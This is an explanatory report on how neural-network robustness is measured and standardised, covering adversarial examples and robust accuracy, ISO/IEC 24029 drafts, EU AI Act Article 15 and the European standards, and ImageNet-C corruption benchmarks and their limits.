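# Statistical and empirical robustness assessment as a standard for neural networks

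## What robustness means and the three ways of assessing it

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple units joined by adjustable links. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object shown. Training on examples sets the strength of the links, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain its performance when its inputs or conditions change, and neural networks often have little of it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that small, deliberate changes to a system's inputs can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing, even on tasks where it normally outperforms people.

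Anyone who buys, certifies or regulates a neural network will want to check it first. Most checks run the network on test inputs, sometimes including inputs designed to fool it, and count the errors. A formal standard could rely on such tests or require mathematical proof, and the choice depends on what each can establish.

### From scores to mistakes

Researchers have studied image classifiers more than any other case. The network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The network computes a score for each class from these numbers, and its answer is the highest-scoring class.

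The margin is the gap between the top two scores. If "cat" scores 4.1 and "dog" 3.3, the answer is "cat" with a margin of 0.8. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) compute the margin as the true class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes, so a negative margin means an error. Inputs where two classes tie for the top score form the decision boundary, and moving an image across it changes the answer.

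A perturbation is a change to an input, whether it comes from fog, a worn-out sensor or an attacker. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. The change must leave the correct answer the same. If an image of a cat is repainted to show a dog, a network that answers "dog" has not made a mistake. Researchers usually keep the correct answer the same by capping the size of the change, and this cap is called the perturbation budget, written ε.

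Two measures of perturbation size are in common use. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every colour value by up to eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change one value by 127 steps if the rest stay the same, but not all 3,072 values by eight steps each, because that change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a robustness figure means little unless the measure and budget are stated with it.

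### Random changes and chosen ones

Fog does not look for the weak spot in a classifier. An attacker does, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference that makes.

The cat picture has a margin of 0.8. Suppose the margin changes only slightly with each colour value, with a slope of 0.01, so that moving one value by 8/255 shifts the margin by about 0.0003. An attacker who knows the slopes can move all 3,072 values in the harmful direction at once. The shifts then add up to 0.96, which is more than the margin, and the classification changes from "cat" to "dog". If the direction of each move is random instead, the perturbation has the same size by either measure, but most of the shifts cancel and the margin typically changes by less than 0.02.

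The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of input values, here about 55. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved more generally that if the decision boundary is fairly flat and lies at ℓ2 distance r from an input with d values, a perturbation in a random direction must have a length of roughly √d × r to change the answer. For ImageNet images, which are larger, √d is about 400. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for two common models of random noise.

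Fawzi and his co-authors also studied an intermediate case, in which m directions are chosen at random and the attacker searches only within them. The factor then falls to √(d/m). If the attacker can use one direction in a hundred, the necessary change is only ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to see in a complex image. They measured this on four networks, and the average was within about 10% of the prediction even at that setting. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail against noise that is mostly random and only slightly controlled by an attacker.

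Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. A deliberate search may find the failure, which is a reason to attack a system even when nobody expects it to face real attackers. If a capable attacker tries hard and can't make the system fail, random events are unlikely to do so.

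Natural perturbations still need their own tests. Heavy fog can change a picture far more than the 8/255 limit allows, so resistance to tiny, deliberately chosen changes does not establish resistance to fog. Croce and colleagues assess blur, fog and similar corruptions by averaging accuracy over types and severities, without an attacker.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

Saying that a system is "robust against attack" means little without a threat model, which describes what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. They may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware maker, for example, wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing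 about it and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall between the two.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, as cryptographers do, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks. Their more basic reason for wanting a threat model is that, without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits can always replace the picture.

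They acknowledge that the usual budgets match real threats poorly. An attacker can rewrite most of a malware file, for example, as long as it still does its damage. They defend budgets that allow only small changes on the grounds that a network that fails even within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. A network that withstands these small changes may still fail against such attackers.

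For a given threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly requires determining, for each image, whether any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. This is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice exact methods do not scale to large networks.

Researchers therefore attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. An attack can miss a perturbation that exists, so this count can be too high but never too low. Croce's group call it an upper bound, and its accuracy depends on how good the attack is. Attacks can also fail because the information they rely on is obscured, even though the network is no easier to defend, an effect known as gradient masking. A certificate covers only the images for which a proof of robustness succeeds,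 and it often understates robustness by a wide margin. If the certificates are correct, the true share of robust images lies between the certified share and the share that survives attack. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), the share that survived attack was higher than the certified share at every budget tested.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the highest robust accuracy among the 98 networks in that category. Of the 10,000 test images, the network classifies about 9,360 correctly when they are unaltered and 7,528 correctly under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. The attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct images that the attack causes the network to misclassify, is therefore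 about 19.6%. Papers routinely report a figure like 75.28% as "robust accuracy" without qualification, but it is strictly an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy on this test set.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly publish worldwide standards for information technology, classified methods of assessing robustness in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). This technical report, numbered TR 24029-1, provides background and sets no requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

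ISO/IEC defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No real system could meet that definition literally, so ISO/IEC asks for goals that specify the inputs and the metrics. Requiring only that a network be robust to inputs unlike its training data is too vague, because the same network could comply fully or not at all depending on which inputs the tester picks.

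Statistical methods are the most common. The evaluator runs the network on specified datasets, computes a reproducible measure such as accuracy, and checks whether it reaches a target. To test robustness, the evaluator repeats the measurement on data from changed conditions. The system counts as robust if the drop in the measure is small enough.

Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a property holds throughout a stated region of inputs, so an evaluator would use them to learn whether a system *always* stays within its safety bounds. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers these methods, which can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. They mostly establish stability, meaning that the output does not change much when the input does. A stable system is not necessarily robust, since a classifier that answers "cat" to every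 input is perfectly stable but useless.

Empirical methods, as ISO/IEC defines them, rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. Field trials are the typical example. The evaluator judges whether the behaviour observed in a given scenario is satisfactory. Because the results depend partly on judgement, another team may not reproduce them, and ISO/IEC advises using these methods alongside statistical ones.

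The technical report warns that testing is unlikely to cover a large enough variety of inputs to guarantee anything about performance. For example, if each colour value may change by up to eight steps in either direction, it can take up to 17 settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted variants, a number of some 3,780 digits. ISO/IEC doesn't present proof as easy either, because networks are so large that the mathematics usually needs approximations.

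Machine-learning researchers use "empirical" differently from ISO/IEC, as the opposite of "certified". Jung and Szyller call a defence empirical if it has no formal guarantee, so that its robustness has to be shown by attacking it. NIST similarly describes many protections as "empirical and limited in nature", adopted because they seem to work and not because anyone has proved them secure. Neither usage refers to field trials or expert opinion, as ISO/IEC's does. An attack with fixed settings on a fixed dataset is reproducible, so an experiment that researchers call empirical falls under ISO/IEC's *statistical* heading. The draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), includes adversarial testing among the statistical methods.

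Here, *empirical assessment* means all testing that observes a network's behaviour instead of proving properties of it, including attacks and field trials. A *statistical method* is a type of empirical assessment that produces a reproducible measurement on specified or sampled data and compares it with a threshold. *Formal method* has its ISO/IEC meaning.

### Finding faults, ranking systems, deciding pass or fail

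People run robustness tests for different purposes, and a test that serves one of them well can be nearly worthless for another.

A developer looking for faults wants to find as many failures as possible, and the worst ones, so even one adversarial example is useful, whatever the average. Jung and Szyller built an audit on this principle. They took training images close to the decision boundary, replaced each label with the most plausible wrong one, and trained the network on these images, which they call canaries, along with the rest of the training set. They then searched for small perturbations that brought back the true label. In one network trained on attacked images to make it more robust, with canaries making up 1% of the training set, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images, while the audit recovered the true label on 91.10% of the canaries the network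 had learned. Some of that gap comes from the design, since a small perturbation should easily restore the true label of a borderline image that the network has learned to mislabel, but the audit does expose weak spots that an average conceals.

Ranking networks does not require exact scores. If the attacks used by a leaderboard such as RobustBench overstate every network's robustness by five points, the order is still correct. The order becomes unreliable when the attacks work well on some networks and badly on others, so Croce and colleagues exclude several kinds of defence that tend to make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness. Some measures are useful only for comparison. For example, the ISO/IEC draft advises against using two of the methods it describes alone as an absolute assessment.

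A pass or fail decision needs a number that is right, or at least wrong only in the safe direction. Suppose a standard required 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 on a given test set. A network fails if an attack reduces its accuracy to 65%. The network with 75.28% has not been shown to pass, because a better attack might reduce its accuracy to 68%. Attack results can therefore prove failure but not success. A certified accuracy of 70% would prove a pass, while a certified 40% would leave the result undecided. Purely random perturbations pose less of a problem, since a tester can take the mean of a sample and calculate its likely error.

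The two kinds of claim also differ in how they can be refuted. A certificate is a claim that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer for a given image, so one counterexample refutes it. A reported robust accuracy of 75.28% already includes failures on nearly a quarter of the images, so, as Jung and Szyller point out, no single adversarial example can contradict it. An inspector who doubts the figure has to redo the measurement with a stronger attack.

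A standard needs this third kind of test because someone will approve or reject a product based on it. The ISO/IEC workflow leads to such a decision. Its steps are to state the goals and metrics, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system met its objective. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, and a developer whose system falls short returns to an earlier step, where they may change the metrics, among other things. This is sensible for an engineer who is still learning what to measure, but in a certification scheme it would let an applicant who failed switch to an easier metric and pass.

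## What published and draft standards require

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, the draft third part of the ISO/IEC series, makes it harder for an applicant to pass by switching to an easier metric. It requires organisations to choose their thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing, but it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. In the European Union, robustness will soon be a legal duty for many AI systems. The committee responsible for specifying this duty only began work on the present version of its robustness standard in August 2026.

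### The international draft on statistical methods

The draft dates from December 2025 and is about 16 pages long. Its scope, stated in a single sentence, is to provide a methodology for using statistical methods to assess the robustness properties of neural networks. ISO/IEC noted in the second part of the series that statistics can demonstrate robustness but not prove it.

National standards bodies had until 27 April 2026 to vote on the draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). ISO/IEC recorded the close of voting the next day. Its catalogue entry showed the same stage in June, and the document was still listed as a draft in September, so the wording can still change.

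In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The draft divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, and most of its requirements apply before release. At inception, the organisation must document its robustness objectives and the metrics for measuring them. It should also describe the perturbations the network will face, how much they vary and how strong they get. For a self-driving car, this could mean dividing the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions. If new risks turn up during development, the organisation must set new thresholds for them.

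The main tests come at verification and validation. The organisation must cover as much of the intended use as possible with representative data, and check each part against its own threshold. It must test perturbations separately where it can, and in meaningful combinations. For example, it might test a road-sign reader in fog, in glare, and in both together. The organisation may split its test data into regions, but it must justify the split, because one chosen for convenience could hide a weakness.

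Deployment can change a network's behaviour even if nobody retrains it, because new hardware may calculate with less precision, so ISO/IEC recommends testing for this. Once the system is in operation, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent its actual use and test the network against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. A network that keeps learning must be tested on both its old and its new data, to check that it hasn't gained one ability by losing another. Any later re-evaluation must repeat the original tests. When the system is retired, ISO/IEC recommends a final assessment, mainly to help whoever designs the replacement.

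All of these duties depend on how the organisation defines the system's intended domain, the range of inputs it is supposed to handle. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise and rare words test its robustness within the domain, while Austrian German tests its robustness outside it. Adversarial examples also fall under in-domain robustness. The organisation must document which kind of robustness it is assessing, so it can leave Austrian speakers out of the assessment if it says so.

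A system can also be robust through organisational measures, even if its network does not always give the right answer. For example, it can detect unfamiliar conditions and hand control to a person. The assessment may then measure how well the system detects those conditions.

The organisation can specify the behaviour it expects in four ways. *Stability* here requires an unchanged output, while *sensitivity* concerns whether the output stays within set limits. *Relevance* concerns which parts of the input influenced the output and whether a person finds that acceptable. *Reachability* applies to networks that control a system over time, and concerns whether that system can enter a particular set of states, such as a collision. ISO/IEC cautions that judgements of relevance are subjective and hard to generalise across inputs, and that in testing reachability, a sample of action sequences can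 miss the one that leads to an accident.

The draft then sets out five families of measures:

| Family | What the tester measures | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The fall in a score between expected and unexpected conditions | Pass or fail |
| Targeted tests | The share of cases in which a specified change, such as a typing error, causes the wrong response | Pass or fail |
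| Reliability engineering | The estimated probability that the network violates a robustness property | Pass or fail |
| Separability metrics | An estimate of the smallest change that would alter the answer | Comparison only |
| Curvature analysis | How simple or curved the geometry of the network's outputs is | Comparison only |

A short closing clause on adversarial robustness names some attacks that testers "can" use, so it does not require any of them.

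### Who sets the thresholds

The organisation must set the threshold for each of the three pass-or-fail families in advance, based on the task, domain, use case, existing knowledge and good practice. The draft contains no figures and does not name an outside body that must approve the organisation's reasons.

Under the draft, a system "shall be considered robust" if its drop in accuracy is below the manufacturer's threshold. If a network reads 96% of road signs correctly in clear weather and 88% in fog, a manufacturer that allows a drop of ten percentage points must call it robust to fog, while one that allows only five cannot. Both have followed the draft if they documented good reasons for their thresholds, so a buyer told that a product meets the draft would learn little without knowing the threshold.

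The requirement to set thresholds in advance also has a gap. An organisation that sets no thresholds at inception must set them during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". By then it may know roughly how well its network performs in fog, and it can choose a threshold that the network will meet. The rule still stops the organisation from changing the threshold after the formal assessment.

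A single threshold would not suit every system, because a drop of ten points might be harmless in a photo-sorting app and intolerable in a braking system. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the EU's AI Act, argues that no system has a single, permanent degree of robustness. Robustness depends on the kind of performance that has to hold up, the disturbances expected and the place of use. The paper proposes standards in several layers, with technical options suited to the use case, the data and the model, rather than leaving each provider to work this out alone. The European Commission's request for standards also recognised the need for such options, but the planned standards are still general and do not yet include them.

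### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, places extensive duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are those whose failures could harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

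Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

The fourth paragraph of the article says that the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that may arise inside it or in its environment, including through contact with people and other systems. Accepted ways to achieve this include backup components and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

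The fifth paragraph deals with unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It covers tampering with training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The countermeasures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

Fog and failing sensors therefore belong mainly under the fourth paragraph, and deliberately chosen perturbations under the fifth. The European standards follow this division, with one working group drafting the robustness standard and another the cybersecurity standard. A network could do well on the robustness standard's tests while its resistance to attack is left to the cybersecurity standard.

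Article 15 sets no minimum score and does not specify whether to use testing or proof. Article 9, on risk management, goes somewhat further. The text published in 2024 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and appropriate to the system's purpose. This closely resembles what ISO/IEC calls a statistical method, but Article 9 doesn't set a figure either.

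In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the Act into a list of checks that an assessor could carry out. They list seven for Article 15. Five are tests: stress testing, detecting shifts in the data, injecting faults, adversarial testing by a red team, and checking whether the system's stated confidence matches its performance. The other two are controls: backup components and a way to hand over to a human. The only check under robustness to attacks is to "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted", so a system could meet it despite doing badly in the test. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the list as exhaustive, but it shows that the Act gives an assessor little basis for passing or failing a system without a more detailed standard.

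### How a standard acquires legal weight

A harmonised standard is meant to supply that detail. The Commission requests the standard, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it. They then put the draft out for public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the benefit to companies as legal certainty.

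Companies can show compliance without using harmonised standards, but the presumption of conformity gives them a strong reason to use them. The presumption would apply even if the robustness test in a standard were weak. Depending on the system, either the provider or an independent "notified body" assesses conformity, so in some cases the company that chooses the threshold would also check the result.

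Neither publication by ISO/IEC nor adoption as a European standard is enough for a standard to create a presumption of conformity with the Act. ETUC reported that CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, to enquiry for direct adoption but did not intend it to be harmonised under the Act. Likewise, even if ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 becomes an international standard, complying with it will not by itself create a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

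The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the AI Act that year through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, now shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in eight categories listed in the Act's Annex III, have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. High-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover has until August 2028.

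### The European robustness standard

The Commission first requested standards for the Act in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU, which projected delivery in the second half of that year. The Commission listed accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. In May 2025, DIN, the German standards body, described the draft European standard prEN 18229-2 as the part on "Accuracy and robustness" in its project entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework*.

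Many of the committee's drafts were late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed ones. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could also skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a flaw reported during the enquiry could remain in the published standard until its revision.

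At the start of 2026, the combined draft on accuracy and robustness seemed close to public enquiry. ETUC reported that the working group had reviewed the remaining objections by 30 January and planned to send its final version to the Commission around February. By July, however, prEN 18229-2 had become a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed three parts of the series, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on robustness. Accuracy now has its own part, prEN 18229-4, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness became prEN 18229-5, which DIN lists as a project begun on 4 August 2026. The listings give no reason for the split.

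The old number causes confusion. In November 2026, DIN still listed part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes a standard on transparency. A non-binding guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, points companies to prEN 18229-2 as a key technical reference, but the current draft under that number contains requirements on transparency.

Other parts of the series are much further along. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the enquiry on human oversight ran until 7 October, according to DIN. DIN's entry for the robustness part lists a start date and a planned number but no draft, and none appears to have been published since.

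There may still be enough time, but not much. The committee's cybersecurity draft went to enquiry in May 2026, and publication was planned for January 2027, about eight months later. On the same schedule, the robustness draft would need to reach enquiry by about April 2027 to be published before the December deadline, and the Commission would still have to cite it in the Official Journal. The committee can work quickly. Its draft on quality management failed to win enough support in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, but the finished standard, EN 18286, was published by July. If the robustness standard is late, the duty in Article 15 will still apply, and providers will have to show compliance without the presumption.

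Outside researchers will have few chances to examine the tests before the enquiry because the committee's ongoing projects are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. Openness matters for robustness in particular because attack specialists are most likely to notice a test that gradient masking could defeat.

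### The draft on cybersecurity

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft from May 2026, deals with deliberate attacks and supports the fifth paragraph of Article 15. It covers the threats named in that paragraph and groups countermeasures by the Act's five aims, which are to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. An annex lists the requirements of the Act that the standard is intended to cover.

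The introduction states that the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", because nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. Its aim is an appropriate level of resilience in line with the state of the art. This is consistent with the limits of attack testing and with the Act, which requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, not immunity. A provider could therefore satisfy this standard, and gain the presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited it, with a system that an unforeseen attack would still defeat.

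CEN-CENELEC also recognises that some techniques are immature or unavailable for some types of system. A provider that cannot reasonably use a technique may apply an alternative and justify this in its technical documentation. As in the ISO/IEC draft, much then depends on how good the provider's written reasons are and on who reads them.

Clause 11 of the draft, "Verification and testing requirements", has separate headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team testing. The adversarial testing heading has subheadings on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and "Attacker knowledge assumptions". How much the attacker is assumed to know can decide the result of a test. The strictest assumption is full knowledge, which Carlini and colleagues recommended.

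The clause ends with "Acceptance criteria". According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but objective criteria need not specify numbers. A rule requiring the provider to set a threshold in advance and then meet it would also qualify, and would leave the choice of threshold to the provider, as the ISO/IEC draft does.

### Standards already published

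Several published standards deal with robustness, but many contain no robustness test. Under robustness, the AI Standards Hub's *Strategies and roadmaps* lists a vocabulary of trustworthiness and a technical framework for shared machine-learning systems. It also lists ISO/IEC 15026-2, which sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a certain property. The standard requires this documentation, but the evidence could be a proof, an attack test or years of field data, and the argument could be strong or weak with any of them.

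The ninth of the 13 principles in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is to "conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted these baseline security requirements on 8 December 2025. They apply to AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including deep neural networks and generative AI, but are not meant for academic systems built only for research. The principles fill about six pages, which leaves little room for test procedures, and none of their headings includes a robustness threshold. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking whether a system complies. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, so ETSI's standard is not a substitute for the missing robustness part.

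IEEE 3129-2023 comes closest to prescribing a robustness test. The standard, from the engineering association IEEE, specifies tests and indicators for image-recognition services, covering both common corruptions, such as noise and blur, and adversarial attacks. A buyer could use it to ask competing suppliers for comparable measurements. The ISO/IEC draft does not ensure comparability because each organisation chooses its own metrics and perturbations. IEEE 3129-2023 covers only image recognition, so it does not apply to speech recognisers or programs that screen job applications.

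## Scores computed from test data

The simplest method in the ISO/IEC draft is to measure the drop in performance between normal and altered conditions. The tester computes the same metric on a set of inputs from each, such as photographs of road signs in clear weather and in fog, and compares the difference with a threshold.

The result depends on how the tester builds the altered set. ISO/IEC allows testers to transform the reference images or collect new ones. If software adds fog to the reference images, each sign appears once with fog and once without, so any change in the network's answers comes from the fog. New images are more realistic, but they may show different roads and come from different cameras.

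ISO/IEC (2021) warned that an unsuitable metric can mislead. If one sign in a hundred is a stop sign, a network could misread every stop sign in fog and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. Chance can also shift a score measured on a few hundred images by a few points in either direction.

### ImageNet-C

The best-known altered set is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of computer-generated corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and light effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered versions of each image.

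Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of the error rates would give the harder corruptions more weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E(s) is the share of wrong answers at severity s, the corruption error for one type is:

CE = [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] for the network ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

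The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruption types, written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with 80 on Gaussian noise and 57 on brightness. SqueezeNet makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on unaltered images but scores 104.4, partly because it does badly on JPEG compression.

An average score can hide changes in how networks rank against each other. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of networks on ImageNet-C can change with severity, using seven levels of contrast as an example. The choice of corruptions matters even more. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, compares the rankings of the same networks under different corruptions. Of 253 pairs of corruptions, only eight had a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A manufacturer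 that chooses its own corruptions, as the ISO/IEC draft allows, therefore has a fair chance of finding some on which its network does well.

### How a better network can fail

Suppose the limit on the drop in accuracy is six percentage points. Network A, like the sign reader in the earlier example, reads 96% of road signs correctly in clear weather and 88% in fog, while network B reads 75% and 70%. A fails with a drop of eight points and B passes with a drop of five, even though A misreads 12% of signs in fog and B misreads 30%.

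A's manufacturer could even pass by making A less accurate in clear weather. If that accuracy fell to 93% and accuracy in fog stayed at 88%, the drop would be five points.

Expressing the drop as a share of the original accuracy doesn't help, since A loses 8.3% of its accuracy and B only 6.7%. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports this relative drop together with the accuracy on corrupted images, which would show that A is better. A separate minimum for accuracy in clear weather might exclude B, but A would still fail, so the rule needs a minimum for accuracy in fog.

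The problem also arises with real networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a second score, relative mCE, which counts only the rise in errors from unaltered to corrupted images. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on all 15 types of corruption, but robustness measured by relative mCE appeared to decline slightly from AlexNet to the ResNet networks. ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on unaltered images but, on average, only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. A drop score penalizes it for improving more on unaltered images than on corrupted ones.

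Drops in accuracy can help researchers separate robustness from general accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model that falls from 80% on standard data to 75% on altered data with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, even though it is slightly less accurate on the altered data. To test whether a training technique adds robustness or merely makes a network more accurate in general, they use ordinary networks to fit a trend line that predicts accuracy on altered data from accuracy on standard data. A network's *effective robustness* is the number of percentage points by which it beats this prediction. If the trend predicts 72% and the network achieves 75%, its effective robustness is three points.

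A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both sets, so Taori and colleagues also compare each network's accuracy on altered data with that of the same network without the technique. On one test of small changes between video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the same network without that training. Effective robustness is useful for studying training techniques, but someone deciding whether to approve a sign reader needs to know how many signs it misreads in fog.

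### From simulated fog to real fog

Software can add fog to a million photographs of signs overnight, while photographing that many signs in real fog would take years. But the edited photographs are a useful test only if a network's results on them predict its results in real fog.

Taori and colleagues compared the effective robustness of 204 ImageNet models on simulated corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test. The correlation was only 0.24. This shows that a good average on corruptions is not a measure of robustness in general. It does not show that simulated fog is a poor guide to real fog, because ImageNetV2 is not a weather test. Some corruptions were better predictors than others, and *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that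 some selections of corruptions were much more predictive.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, using networks that label every pixel in a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. All the networks had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The team tested them on simulated corruptions of medium severity and on real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

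| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first figure that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks. The results for individual conditions are much less reassuring. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a manufacturer testing its sign reader on simulated fog would be using one of the weakest proxies in the study. Simulated snow had the highest correlation even though it looked different from real snow to a human observer, so appearance was a poor guide to which simulations would work. *CrowdCC* matched its simulated rain and snow to real photographs on selected measures of appearance,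 but did not check whether the rankings of networks carry over to real weather.

Even the correlation of 0.759 needs careful interpretation, because it compares raw scores and better networks tend to score higher in all conditions. Taori et al. removed that effect before computing their 0.24. A correlation also reflects the order of the networks, not the size of their losses. If every network lost five points in simulated fog and 20 in real fog, the correlation could be perfect, and a test that allowed a loss of six points in simulated fog would pass them all.

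More recent evidence is limited. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares image classifiers trained in three ways and finds that they rank differently on ImageNet-C than under natural shifts. However, the ImageNet-C results for two of the three methods each come from a single training run, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

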